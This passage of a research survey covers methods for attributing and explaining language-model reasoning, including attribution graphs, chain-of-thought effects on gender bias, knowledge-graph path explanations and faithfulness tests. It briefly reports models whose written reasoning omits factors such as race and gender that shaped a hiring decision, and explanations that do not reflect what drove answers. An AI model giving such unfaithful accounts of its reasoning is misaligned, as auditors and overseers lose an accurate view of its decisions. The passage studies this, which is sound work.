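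*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) measured how much direct attributions miss in long conversations with AI agents. In one conversation, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. The claim depended on the customer's health reason for cancelling and on an insurance record the agent had looked up. A direct attribution gave its highest score to the preceding message, which only confirmed the cancellation.

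The method repeats the attribution. It finds the messages that most influenced the claim, then the messages that influenced those, and so on back to the user's own words. On four open models, direct attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while repeated attribution found 82% to 94%. Language models produced the reference answers for this test, and people checked only a sample of them.

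Researchers can also apply the method to a closed model's conversation by running an open model on the transcript. This is less useful for studying bias because the attributions describe the open model, which may respond to a name differently from the closed model that made the decision.

The prompt can also keep a direct influence late in the reasoning. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed sentences one at a time from the prompts and reasoning of four open models and measured how the probability of each later sentence changed. The prompt's influence, relative to that of the earlier reasoning, started high, fell, and then generally rose again to a peak between 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models were checking their answers against the question. An explanation therefore has to include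 both the prompt's direct influence and its influence through the reasoning.

### How CAGE combines direct and indirect influence

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), a method for tracing influence through the text a model writes before it answers. CAGE represents every token in the prompt and the model's output as a node in a graph. Unlike a knowledge graph, this graph contains no outside facts.

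For each generated token, a base method such as integrated gradients (IG) scores all earlier tokens, including those the model wrote itself. In practice, Walker and Ewetz average the scores over sentences, so each node stands for a sentence. CAGE then turns the scores into the weights of the graph's edges:

Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0)

Tᵢⱼ is the base method's score for the influence of node j on node i, and Aᵢⱼ is the resulting weight. The formula replaces negative scores with 0 and makes the weights on edges into each generated node add up to 1. Edges run only from earlier text to later text, so the graph has no loops.

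To find the influence along a route, CAGE multiplies the weights of its edges. It then adds up all the routes:

total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A contains the direct influences, A² contains those that pass through one intermediate node, and so on. I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the hiring model writes one sentence before its answer, with these weights:

| | Name | Rest of the prompt | Intermediate sentence |
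|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight on the sentence | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Direct weight on the answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total influence on the answer | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48 | – |

The name has half as much direct influence on the answer as the rest of the prompt. It has slightly more influence than the rest of the prompt when the attribution also includes influence that passes through the sentence the model writes before answering. If the model answers without writing anything first, CAGE gives the same result as direct attribution.

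### What the weights leave out

CAGE keeps only the proportions of the base scores, so scores of 0.01 and 0.03 produce the same weights as scores of 0.1 and 0.3. It therefore loses completeness even when IG supplies the scores. A total of 0.52 does not mean that changing the name would move the probability of "No" by 52 percentage points, and an auditor can't use the totals to compare the size of a bias between two decisions.

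Removing negative scores can hide bias too. If a model accepts a woman even though her name counted against her, the name's score for "Yes" is negative and CAGE sets it to 0. Walker and Ewetz removed negative scores because such scores can cancel one another or flip signs repeatedly along a route. In one test with Qwen3-14B, dropping both of CAGE's constraints removed nearly all of its advantage over direct attributions.

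Multiplying the weights can also give the name too much credit. Suppose the model writes "Emily has five years of experience". The name may have a large weight on that sentence because the sentence repeats it, while the answer may depend only on the five years. CAGE would still pass part of the sentence's influence back to the name, since the weights don't record which part of the sentence affected the answer.

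Swapping the name can show whether it affects the model's answer, directly or through its reasoning, if the model writes that reasoning again after the swap. Keeping the old reasoning would measure only the name's direct effect. The reasoning can vary from run to run, so the auditor may need several runs with each name to separate the effect of the swap from chance.

### How well CAGE did in tests

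Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attributions on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five base methods. The tasks were listing facts from the prompt, solving maths problems and answering questions that require several steps.

For the maths problems, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences and measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal attributions. They also deleted the highest-scoring sentences first and tracked the probability of the model's original output. A lower deletion score means that the probability fell faster, so the explanation is more faithful. The table gives the maths results for two base methods, with direct attribution before each arrow and CAGE after it. The perturbation method is occlusion applied to whole sentences.

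| Model | Coverage, IG | Coverage, perturbation | Deletion score, IG | Deletion score, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.257 → 0.229 | 0.289 → 0.213 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.429 → 0.412 | 0.285 → 0.221 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.310 → 0.297 | 0.238 → 0.184 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 → 0.580 | 0.230 → 0.425 | 0.204 → 0.196 | 0.195 → 0.154 |

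CAGE had the better deletion score in all 120 comparisons across models, tasks, base methods and two versions of the test. The average improvement was 11% to 16%, depending on the task and model size. The 40% gain that the paper highlights is for coverage, which is weaker evidence of faithfulness because it assumes that the model used all the relevant sentences about equally.

The choice of base method can matter more than the graph. On Llama 3 8B, direct attributions from perturbation had a better deletion score (0.285) than IG with CAGE (0.412). The test somewhat favours perturbation, because the test and the perturbation method replace sentences with the same end-of-text token. CAGE also did not improve IG's coverage on either 8B model.

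*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar sum over routes for models that reason about images as well as text. Walker and Ewetz did not test CAGE on social bias. A direct test would be to give a model many counterfactual pairs, let it reason about each text, and check whether the name's total influence is higher in the pairs where the decision changes.

### Does written reasoning reduce gender bias?

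*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a model to "think step by step" makes its answers less biased. It used five open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B, and QwQ 32B, which was trained to reason.

The questions came from the gender sections of BBQ, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SocioEconomicQA, which includes questions such as "Who consistently misses bill payments?" Pearman and colleagues gave every question a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped option and an "unknown" option, which was always correct. Their bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of anti-stereotyped ones, which is equivalent to BBQ's score for ambiguous questions.

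The table shows the results for two models, with immediate answers before each arrow and answers after written reasoning following it.

| Test | Llama 3 8B: "unknown" | Llama 3 8B: bias | Mistral 7B: "unknown" | Mistral 7B: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 43.2% → 76.1% | 0.235 → 0.057 | 64.5% → 94.8% | 0.140 → −0.002 |
| SocioEconomicQA | 22.1% → 31.3% | 0.24 → 0.21 | 64.7% → 79.5% | 0.21 → 0.11 |
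| StereoSet | 32.2% → 40.4% | 0.15 → 0.20 | 59.6% → 59.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 45.8% → 48.5% | 0.038 → 0.073 | 69.1% → 83.2% | 0.042 → 0.038 |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the measured bias on BBQ but did much less on the other tests. On StereoSet, Llama chose "unknown" more often after reasoning, but its bias score rose because its anti-stereotyped answers fell more (from 26.7% to 20.0%) than its stereotyped answers (from 41.2% to 39.6%).

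The figures for the other three models are less reliable because two tables in the paper disagree. After reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B chose "unknown" on 99.93% of the BBQ questions according to one table and 81.24% according to the other. Both tables show that reasoning made all three models choose "unknown" less often on SocioEconomicQA. QwQ's share fell from 85% to 68%, but the study limited reasoning to 200 tokens, which may have cut QwQ off before it reached a conclusion.

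Pearman and colleagues conclude that written reasoning corrects the models' behaviour only superficially. Part of their evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that use the numbers inside one of a model's layers to predict which kind of answer the model chose. Most probes were accurate whether or not the model had reasoned first, which they take as a sign that gender bias remains in the network.

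That conclusion goes further than the evidence. According to the paper's appendix, the probes read the model's internal numbers at the position of the answer. Any model has to represent its choice there, so a probe could do equally well on an unbiased model. A better test would check whether the gender in the question still affects those numbers in a way that can change the answer.

The differences between tests are better evidence that the improvement is superficial. In their reasoning, some models repeated sentences word for word from other versions of the BBQ questions, so they had probably seen the test during training. The models wrote openly biased statements only in response to SocioEconomicQA, which Pearman and colleagues describe as newer than the models' training data. The models may have learned to answer "unknown" to familiar questions without becoming less biased elsewhere. But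 SocioEconomicQA also covers a different subject, money, which could explain part of the difference.

Written reasoning can therefore reduce biased answers in at least some models and on some tests, but the study does not show what happens to the bias inside the network. Similarly, in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, reasoning removed the gaps between groups only under some prompts.

### Biased answers without biased wording

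An auditor reading a model's reasoning might look for openly prejudiced statements. *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such statements predict biased answers. The researchers collected 250,976 pieces of reasoning about BBQ questions and had a language model label several kinds of behaviour in them. Their main analysis covered about half of the pieces, which came from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

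The strongest predictor of a stereotyped answer was "overthinking", in which the model repeatedly expresses doubt or returns to the same options. Unsupported assumptions about a group did not significantly predict bias overall. They had a larger effect on the ambiguous questions, where most of the biased answers occurred, so biased wording is still somewhat informative. When overthinking occurred together with such an assumption or with outside claims about a group, up to 30% of the answers were biased, more than 40 times the usual rate.

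These are correlations, and overthinking may be a symptom of bias rather than a cause. When a model doesn't clearly favor either of two answers, it may both overthink and be more easily influenced by a stereotype. The labels can still be useful. Ramineni and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer each question eight times, discarded reasoning that a judge model classified as likely to lead to bias, and took a majority vote among the remaining answers. Compared with a vote among all eight, this reduced stereotyped answers from 12.4% to 7.4% and raised accuracy from 72.6% to 77.3%.

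### Causal graphs of the concepts a model uses

Sentences are not the only possible nodes for a graph of a model's reasoning. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, use concepts such as "fever" or "light sensitivity" instead. Their graph describes how a model generally handles a task rather than how it reached one answer. They build it in four phases:

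1. The model classifies a collection of texts. Its predictions replace the correct labels, because the aim is to explain the model, including its mistakes.
2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, then labels which classes each concept supports in each text. The method drops concepts that are rarely present or that usually support every class equally.
3. The model rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time. For example, it might change "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "I feel a strong headache since this morning". The method rejects a rewrite if the target concept doesn't change as intended or if too many other concepts change.
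4. An algorithm uses the statistical relationships among the concepts to draw arrows between them and towards the prediction.

The third phase is needed because ordinary texts contain too few combinations of concepts. If fever and fatigue nearly always occur together, the algorithm cannot determine which one affects the diagnosis.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B on diagnosing an illness, judging the sentiment of film reviews and choosing the better of two replies to a question. To evaluate the graphs, they checked how well the concepts with arrows into the prediction predicted the model's answer. For Gemini's diagnoses, these concepts predicted the answer with 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for other sets of concepts. For its sentiment judgements, the figures were 80% and 77%.

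In every combination of model and task, the graph's set ranked among the three best in at least half of the trials, compared with about 12% expected by chance. The arrows into the prediction therefore contain some information. The test does not verify longer chains of arrows, which an auditor would need in order to trace an effect from a person's group through an intermediate judgement to a decision.

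None of the tasks measured social bias, and the method might miss it because the model chooses and labels its own concepts. A model might leave gender off its list, just as Claude's written reasoning left out race and gender in the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks. Or the model might label gender as supporting acceptance and rejection equally, and the second phase would then drop it. The graph lets the text affect the prediction only through listed concepts, so in either case the effect of gender could appear under another concept, such as "leadership".

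To test for social bias, researchers would have to add the group to the list themselves and record which group each text mentions, rather than the model's rating of which decision the group supports. People or a separate model would also need to check that the rewrites change the group and keep the qualifications the same. A good first trial would use a model trained to rate women lower on leadership and reject them for it. The graph should then show arrows from gender to leadership and from leadership to rejection. For an ordinary model, researchers could compare the effect predicted from the graph with the change in decisions on new counterfactual pairs.

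## How reasoning over a knowledge graph yields an explanation

CAGE builds its graph from the text a model writes, whereas a knowledge graph holds facts that people or programs recorded independently of the model. To turn these facts into explanations, researchers have the model answer from a path through the graph, use a second network to weight the facts around a question, or remove facts and see how the answer changes. Any of these methods could in principle reveal bias, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model follows different graph paths for two people who differ only in their social group.

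### Answering from a path

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, introduced a method (RoG) that later work still builds on. It distinguishes a relation path, which is a sequence of relations such as "married to, father of", from a reasoning path, which fills in the entities: Alice is married to Bob, and Bob is the father of Charlie. The method has three steps:

1. The language model reads the question and proposes relation paths that might lead to the answer. The software keeps the three likeliest.
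2. A search program starts at the entity named in the question and follows those relations through the graph, collecting every reasoning path that fits.
3. The model reads the question together with all the retrieved paths, then writes an answer and an explanation.

One of the test questions asks for the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. The relation path goes from a championship to the team that won it, and from the team to its stadium. The search finds two matches:

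- 1946 World Series → St. Louis Cardinals → Busch Stadium
- 1946 World Series → St. Louis Cardinals → Roger Dean Stadium

The model answers Busch Stadium, which the test counts as correct, and cites the first path. A reader can check both links. But the two paths use the same relations, so the cited path doesn't explain why the model chose one stadium over the other. An employer's system could likewise cite a sound path for the candidate it chose, even if an equally sound path led to a candidate it rejected.

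Without the graph, ChatGPT answered Sportsman's Park. Luo and colleagues call this a hallucination, but the Cardinals did play there in 1946, the season ChatGPT took the question to be about. A path in the graph can support an answer even when it remains unclear what the question meant.

The method divides the probability of an answer among the relation paths that could lead to it:

P(a | q, G) = Σ P(z | q) × P(a | q, z, G), summed over relation paths z

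Here q is the question, a is the answer and G is the graph. P(z | q) is the probability that the model proposes path z, and the other term is the probability that it gives answer a after using that path. Suppose the model proposes "winner, stadium" with probability 0.7 and "winner, home city" with probability 0.3. If it answers Busch Stadium with probability 0.9 after the first path and 0.2 after the second, the total probability of that answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, of which the stadium path contributes 0.63.

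In practice, the software doesn't compute this sum. The model reads the paths together in one prompt, so the system never measures how much each path contributed to the answer.

Luo and colleagues taught the model which paths to propose by training it on the shortest paths between the entity in each training question and its correct answer. They used Freebase, a public graph of about 126 million triples. A shortest path always reaches the right answer, but not necessarily for a good reason. In the example above, "married to, father of" finds Alice's child, but it would name the wrong child if Bob had one from an earlier marriage.

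The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method. Questions in WebQSP need one or two links, and those in Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) need up to four. The F1 score balances finding all the correct answers against avoiding wrong ones.

| Version | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| No paths | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Random paths | 35.2 | 37.6 |
| Every retrieved answer, with no selection by the model | 49.6 | 22.3 |

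Good paths clearly help. Luo and colleagues write that random paths are worse than none, but this was true only on WebQSP. These averages also don't show that any particular answer came from the path the model cited. Showing that requires separate tests.

Luo and colleagues use "faithful" in their paper's title differently from Jacovi and Goldberg. Luo's team tests faithfulness by checking how many correct answers the retrieved paths reach. A path can pass this test even if the model did not use it and answered from what it learned in training.

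*Graph Visualizations in Prompts for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) still builds on this basic design because the separate steps make the answering stage easier to study. In Think-on-Graph, a similar method, the model explores the graph while it works on the answer instead of planning the whole path first.

### Labelling where each step came from

A model can mix facts from the graph with facts from its own memory. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to label each reasoning step as taken from the graph or inferred, and as effective or ineffective in reaching the answer. Their sample question is which Christopher Nolan film starring Leonardo DiCaprio came out in 2010. The triples that link DiCaprio to the film and the film to Nolan are labeled "from the graph" and "effective". Two other triples also come from the graph but are labeled ineffective.

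A reader can verify a "from the graph" label by looking up the triple, but an "effective" label is harder to trust because the training labels came from Qwen-72B, a larger model that was given the correct answer before it wrote the reasoning. The labels therefore show how Qwen-72B would justify a known answer, and the smaller model learned to imitate them. To check whether a step was effective, a researcher would have to remove the triple and see whether the answer changes.

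KG-TRACES gave a correct first answer to 87.1% of the WebQSP questions and 65.6% of the CWQ questions, compared with 85.7% and 62.6% for RoG. Part of this gain may come from using a newer language model, Qwen2.5 instead of Llama 2. When Wu and colleagues removed the graph and had the model write its own triples, the figures fell to 76.8% and 59.4%. These triples look like recorded facts, so an auditor needs the source labels to distinguish them from triples in the graph.

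Adding paths doesn't always help. The model had no special training for medical questions, and its answers to them scored 0.80 on average without paths and about 0.75 with them. Wu and colleagues suggest that incomplete or poorly matched paths misled the model.

A more recent successor, *Reward on Path* (2026), uses a reward model to score relation paths and guide the language model towards better ones. On CWQ questions whose answers are in the graph, it found a correct answer 80.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for GCR and 64.7% for SubgraphRAG, two earlier methods. Its lead was also large on questions that need three or more links. But as Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Path Matters*, accuracy alone can't show whether a model followed the path that a question implies.

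### Weighting the facts around a question

A system can rank many facts by importance instead of producing a single path. *XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It starts with ConceptNet, a knowledge graph with over 13 million links between everyday concepts, and keeps only the concepts that the language model rates as relevant to the question and its possible answers.

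A graph attention network then processes this smaller graph. It updates the numbers that represent each concept by mixing in its neighbours' numbers, and it gives each neighbour a weight:

weight of neighbour j for concept i = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₗ), summed over the neighbours l of i

The network learns to compute the raw scores s, and the softmax function turns them into weights. A final network combines the result with the language model's representation of the question and picks an answer.

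GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 uses the concepts with the highest weights to write one explanation of why the model chose its answer and another of why the model rejected the alternatives.

A high weight is weak evidence that a concept influenced the answer. Under this formula, a concept's only neighbour always gets a weight of 1, even if that neighbour is irrelevant. The weights also have no sign, so a concept that counted against the answer can rank near the top. In *OKRA*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2025) tried to solve the second problem in a job recommender by training separate sets of weights for positive and negative evidence.

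GPT's explanations of why options were rejected may also give reasons that the original system never used. GPT receives the first explanation and a list of the rejected options, but the published instructions include no weights for those options. Human evaluators gave the explanations an average of 0.87 out of 1, but people had already sent inaccurate ones back for correction. The rating is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful to the system's reasoning.

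The explanation also covers the language model and the graph network together, so it may not apply to decisions an employer makes with the language model alone.

In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), a recommender linked a candidate to a job through the roles of administrative commissioner, assistant and secretary. ChatGPT then turned the graph into a short paragraph. The paragraph doesn't show whether the recommender used "secretary" as evidence of office experience or as a proxy for sex, which an auditor would want to know.

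### Integrated gradients on a graph

Gradients are an alternative to attention weights. If a language model reads triples as text, ordinary integrated gradients (IG) can score every token, and summing the scores of a triple's tokens gives a score for the triple.

A graph neural network takes the graph itself as input. Each node has a list of numbers, called features, and ordinary IG blends these features with a baseline while ignoring the links. Simpson and colleagues replaced the straight line with routes along the links. Graph-based IG uses a node as far as possible from the one it explains as the baseline, and finds all the shortest routes between them. Its attribution for feature j is

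Σ over routes [(1 / number of steps) × Σ over steps (change in feature j × gradient for j at the start of the step)]

Suppose a single route has two steps, and a feature goes from 0 to 1 in the first step and from 1 to 3 in the second. If the gradients at the start of the steps are 0.2 and 0.1, the inner sum is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of steps gives 0.2.

Simpson and colleagues prove a modified form of completeness, in which the attributions add up to the change in output multiplied by the number of routes. However, their proof omits the formula's division by the number of steps. With the formula as printed, the attributions for a single two-step route would add up to only about half of the change. The sum is also approximate, and smaller steps can't improve it because there are no nodes between adjacent ones.

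To test the method on networks that classify nodes, they hid the nodes it ranked as important and measured how far the prediction fell. On one artificial graph, the prediction fell by an average of 0.023 with graph-based IG but rose by 0.055 with ordinary IG using a baseline of zeros. Ordinary IG with a random baseline produced an average drop of 0.021, so nearly all of the improvement on that graph could come from a better baseline. Graph-based IG had a clearer lead on some of the other artificial graphs.

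The experiments did not involve language models. The method chooses the route's starting point based on its distance from the node, so the route is not a reasoning path, and the nodes along it need not be reasons for the prediction.

### Removing facts and rerunning the model

A more direct approach is to change the graph and see how this affects the answer. This works even with closed models, because it needs only their output. In *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) applied it to a system that answers questions about diabetes from a medical knowledge graph.

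KG-SMILE removes random sets of triples, gets a new answer each time and measures how similar it is to the original. It then fits a formula that predicts the similarity from the triples that remain. In simplified form,

similarity = b₀ + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + bₖtₖ

Each t is 1 if its triple is present and 0 if it isn't, and the matching b is that triple's importance. Suppose a graph has two triples. The similarity is 1 with both, 0.4 without the first and 0.9 without the second. The formula fits these results if b₀ is 0.3, b₁ is 0.6 and b₂ is 0.1, so the first triple matters more.

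Backup facts cause the same problem here as backup neurons do in IG². If either of two triples is enough to support an answer, the formula splits the credit between them and understates the effect of removing both.

KG-SMILE used only 20 altered graphs per explanation. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues report an almost perfect fit, with errors no larger than a computer's rounding error. This is probably a warning sign, because a formula with as many adjustable numbers as observations can fit any data exactly. The weighting formula, as printed, also gives the most weight to the altered graphs least like the original, which reverses the usual practice and may be a misprint.

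The researchers used ten questions to compare the highlighted parts of the graph with the parts that should have mattered. The score was 0.878, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It fell to 0.744 when they raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. If answers vary when the graph stays the same, it is harder to tell which changes came from a missing triple.

In *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025) studied a version of Llama 8B that they had fine-tuned on a graph of bioinformatics tools. Their method searches for a small change to the graph that has a large effect. It learns a number between 0 and 1 for each node and link, which determines whether to keep it.

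In the one case study, the model recommended four tools with the full graph, including Scallop and Samtools. With the altered graph, it recommended an almost entirely different set, with an overlap of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the nodes that received the most attention gave an overlap of 0.14, and most random removals changed the answer less.

The method searches for changes that alter the wording of the graph's text, and the researchers run the language model only after the search. The altered graph also left out several tools that the model had recommended, so even a model that only copied tool names from its prompt would have changed its answer.

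### A constructed hiring example

Suppose a path-based system must decide whether to interview Greg or Emily for a warehouse manager position. Their records are identical except for their names and sex. Both have worked as shift supervisors and studied literature.

The clearest sign of bias would be a path that runs through Emily's sex:

- (Emily, sex, female)
- (female, minority among, warehouse managers)

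Both triples could be true, so checking the facts would not reveal the problem, which is that the system used them as a reason to reject her. A proxy, such as membership of a women's sports club, could replace the first triple.

Bias can also affect which path the system chooses, even if neither path mentions sex. The next table applies the formula from *Reasoning on Graphs*. The work path leads to the vacancy from the candidate's past job, and the studies path from the candidate's degree. The last two columns show two ways the system could treat Emily differently.

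| Probability | Greg | Emily, different paths | Emily, same paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| System chooses the work path | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| System chooses the studies path | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Interview, given the work path | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Interview, given the studies path | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Interview overall | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In both cases the individual unfairness is 0.28. If the paths differ, the system would usually explain Greg's result by his experience and Emily's by her degree. Each explanation might seem reasonable by itself, and only comparing them would expose the difference. If the paths are the same, the bias arises when the model turns the path into a decision. Comparing the paths would miss this bias, so an auditor has to compare the decisions as well.

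Changing any name might affect the path slightly, so the auditor also needs control pairs of names from the same group, such as Greg and Brad. Bias is a better explanation if paths differ more often between Greg and Emily than between Greg and Brad.

The data for a large test already exist. Gao and colleagues extended their hiring audit to 48,048 pairs of male and female candidates for 6,006 real job postings. Researchers could turn these profiles into triples, run a path-based system on each pair, and record how often the paths and decisions differ between the two candidates.

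### The closest existing experiments

Some studies have compared explanation paths between groups, but in recommender systems rather than language models. *Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) measures unfairness partly by how varied the paths are for different groups of users. *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023) measures fairness in film and music recommenders by the differences between the averages for gender and age groups. Real groups also differ in what they have watched and listened to, so a difference in their paths may not come from their gender or age.

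*Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closer to a counterfactual test. It changed demographic details in questions to systems that retrieve text before a small language model answers. In 28.52% of cases, the change altered the retrieved material enough to count as a fairness violation, and changes of race accounted for nearly half of the violations. A graph-based system might have the same weakness, but the systems in this study retrieved text passages rather than graph paths.

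*OKRA* uses a knowledge graph for hiring. Schellingerhout and colleagues found that all the models they tested favoured candidates and vacancies in urban areas. They found this by applying fairness measures to the models' recommendations, not by examining the explanations.

In *BiasCause* (2025), four language models generated causal graphs to justify their answers to questions designed to elicit bias. Almost all wrong answers came with a biased graph that included a sensitive group, which suggests that a graph can reveal some biased reasoning. But the models generated these graphs themselves, so a graph could leave out a group that influenced the answer.

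## Do models use the graph paths they display?

Corrupting the facts on a displayed path should change the answer if that path produced it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way, and the path explains little. Researchers have run this test on small models that process a graph with a separate network, and on current models that receive triples as text.

### Corrupting every link

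In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested two models that answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each has a text part, BERT, and a graph part that combines paths from ConceptNet using attention weights. The path with the highest weight serves as the explanation. Raman and colleagues trained each model on the true graph, froze the model, corrupted the whole graph and measured accuracy again.

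They used four simple corruptions:

- Relation swapping exchanges the relations of two randomly chosen links.
- Relation replacement gives a link the relation that makes the least plausible fact. For example, (child, at location, classroom) might become (child, made of, classroom).
- Edge rewiring connects an entity to one that it had no link to before.
- Edge deletion removes all but ten of the links in the graph.

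In a fifth corruption, a program learns by trial and error which new relations to use. It chooses from the least plausible ones and is rewarded when the model's answers stay accurate. In effect, it searches for a graph that makes no sense to people but still works for the model. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of one of the two models. The other showed much the same pattern.

| Graph | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
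|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 53.4 |
| True graph | 66.8 | 56.9 |
| Relation swapping | 67.0 | 53.4 |
| Relation replacement | 66.8 | 53.4 |
| Edge rewiring | 66.6 | 53.4 |
| Edge deletion | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| Learned replacement | 67.3 | 55.2 |

On OpenBookQA, none of the corruptions mattered. Even deleting almost the entire graph left accuracy at 66.8%. The learned corruption scored half a point higher than the true graph, but that is only two or three questions out of 500.

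On CommonsenseQA, the simple corruptions removed all of the graph's benefit, as one would expect if the model used the links' meaning. The learned corruption preserved about half of the benefit. Because the program searched for a corrupted graph that kept the benefit, the result shows that a nonsensical graph can work, but not that most do.

### Why the graph helped anyway

Another test in the study suggests where the benefit on OpenBookQA came from. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph part's output with zeros, accuracy was still 64.8%, so 2.8 of the 4.8 points that the graph had added remained. No information from the graph can reach the answer under this test, so more than half of the benefit must have another source, perhaps the way training with a graph changed the text part. The other 2 points remained under every corruption of the links but disappeared when the entities and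 relations got random embeddings. They may come from which concepts appear in the graph rather than how those concepts are connected.

The result was clearer for RippleNet, a film recommender. It was measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a film the user engaged with above one the user didn't. AUC was 97.46% with the true graph, 97.45% after relation replacement and 90.22% after edge deletion. RippleNet used the fact that two films were connected, but the type of connection made almost no difference, so a recommendation explained by a shared director would have depended very little on the relation being "director".

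People did not find the paths convincing either. Three raters scored the top paths from 0 to 1 for usability (relevance to the question and answer), using samples of 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. The true graph's paths scored 0.081 on CommonsenseQA and 0.111 on OpenBookQA, while paths from the learned corruption scored 0.115 and 0.100. The raters agreed only slightly with one another, so these small differences mean little, but the ratings provide no evidence that the true paths were more useful.

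So the graph helped these models, but largely not through the meaning a person reads in a path. Models may still use a graph's content in some cases, since the simple corruptions removed the benefit on CommonsenseQA. The results may not carry over to current language models. BERT-based systems receive the graph as lists of numbers from a separate network, whereas a current model reads "St. Louis Cardinals → Busch Stadium" as text and can copy the last entity.

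### Training the graph part to agree

In models with two parts, a path may be mere decoration because the text part can settle the answer alone. Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, measured this by cutting off the text part's influence and checking whether the model still chose the same answer:

fidelity = questions with the same answer from both versions / all questions

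They then added a training penalty that grows with the divergence between the two versions' answer probabilities. The table gives fidelity on the test questions, in percent.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, before | After | OpenBookQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8 | 98.7 | 45.5 | 98.0 |
| GreaseLM | 40.7 | 98.0 | 62.7 | 99.6 |
| MHGRN | 51.0 | 95.0 | 73.0 | 97.4 |

The paper's text gives QA-GNN's starting figure on CommonsenseQA as 75.7%, but its table gives 39.8%, and only the table's figure fits the reported gain of 58.9 points. So before the extra training, two of the three models changed their answers to most CommonsenseQA questions when the text part was removed. A path taken from the graph part could hardly explain the original answers to those questions.

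The training barely changed accuracy on CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for QA-GNN and GreaseLM and lowered it by 0.8 points for MHGRN.

Fidelity near 100% is unsurprising because the penalty encourages this agreement. Hiding parts of the graph is a more informative test. Hiding 10% of the nodes lowered the retrained QA-GNN's accuracy by around 10% but barely changed the original model's. Hiding the nodes with the highest attention weights lowered accuracy more than hiding random ones, so the weights contain some information about which nodes matter.

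Even so, the graph part can give the right answer for reasons that the path doesn't show. Zhai and Zubiaga cite earlier work in which just counting the kinds of links in the graph did about as well as a complex graph network. A stricter test would be to replace the relations in the retrained models' graphs with implausible ones, as Raman and colleagues did, and see whether accuracy falls.

High fidelity also does not prevent bias. The penalty rewards agreement on every answer, including stereotyped ones, so the graph part may learn to reproduce the text part's stereotypes.

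### Valid paths chosen after the answer

Language models that write out their own paths can invent links. Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR), a successor to Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), prevents this. Software first lists every path of up to two links from the entity in the question, then blocks any token that would depart from this list while the model writes a path. The model then proposes an answer without this restriction, and a second, general-purpose model reads ten such paths and gives the final answer.

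*Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro's master's thesis in Milan, reports that 16% of RoG's paths did not exist in the graph. The figure for GCR was 0%, as its design guarantees.

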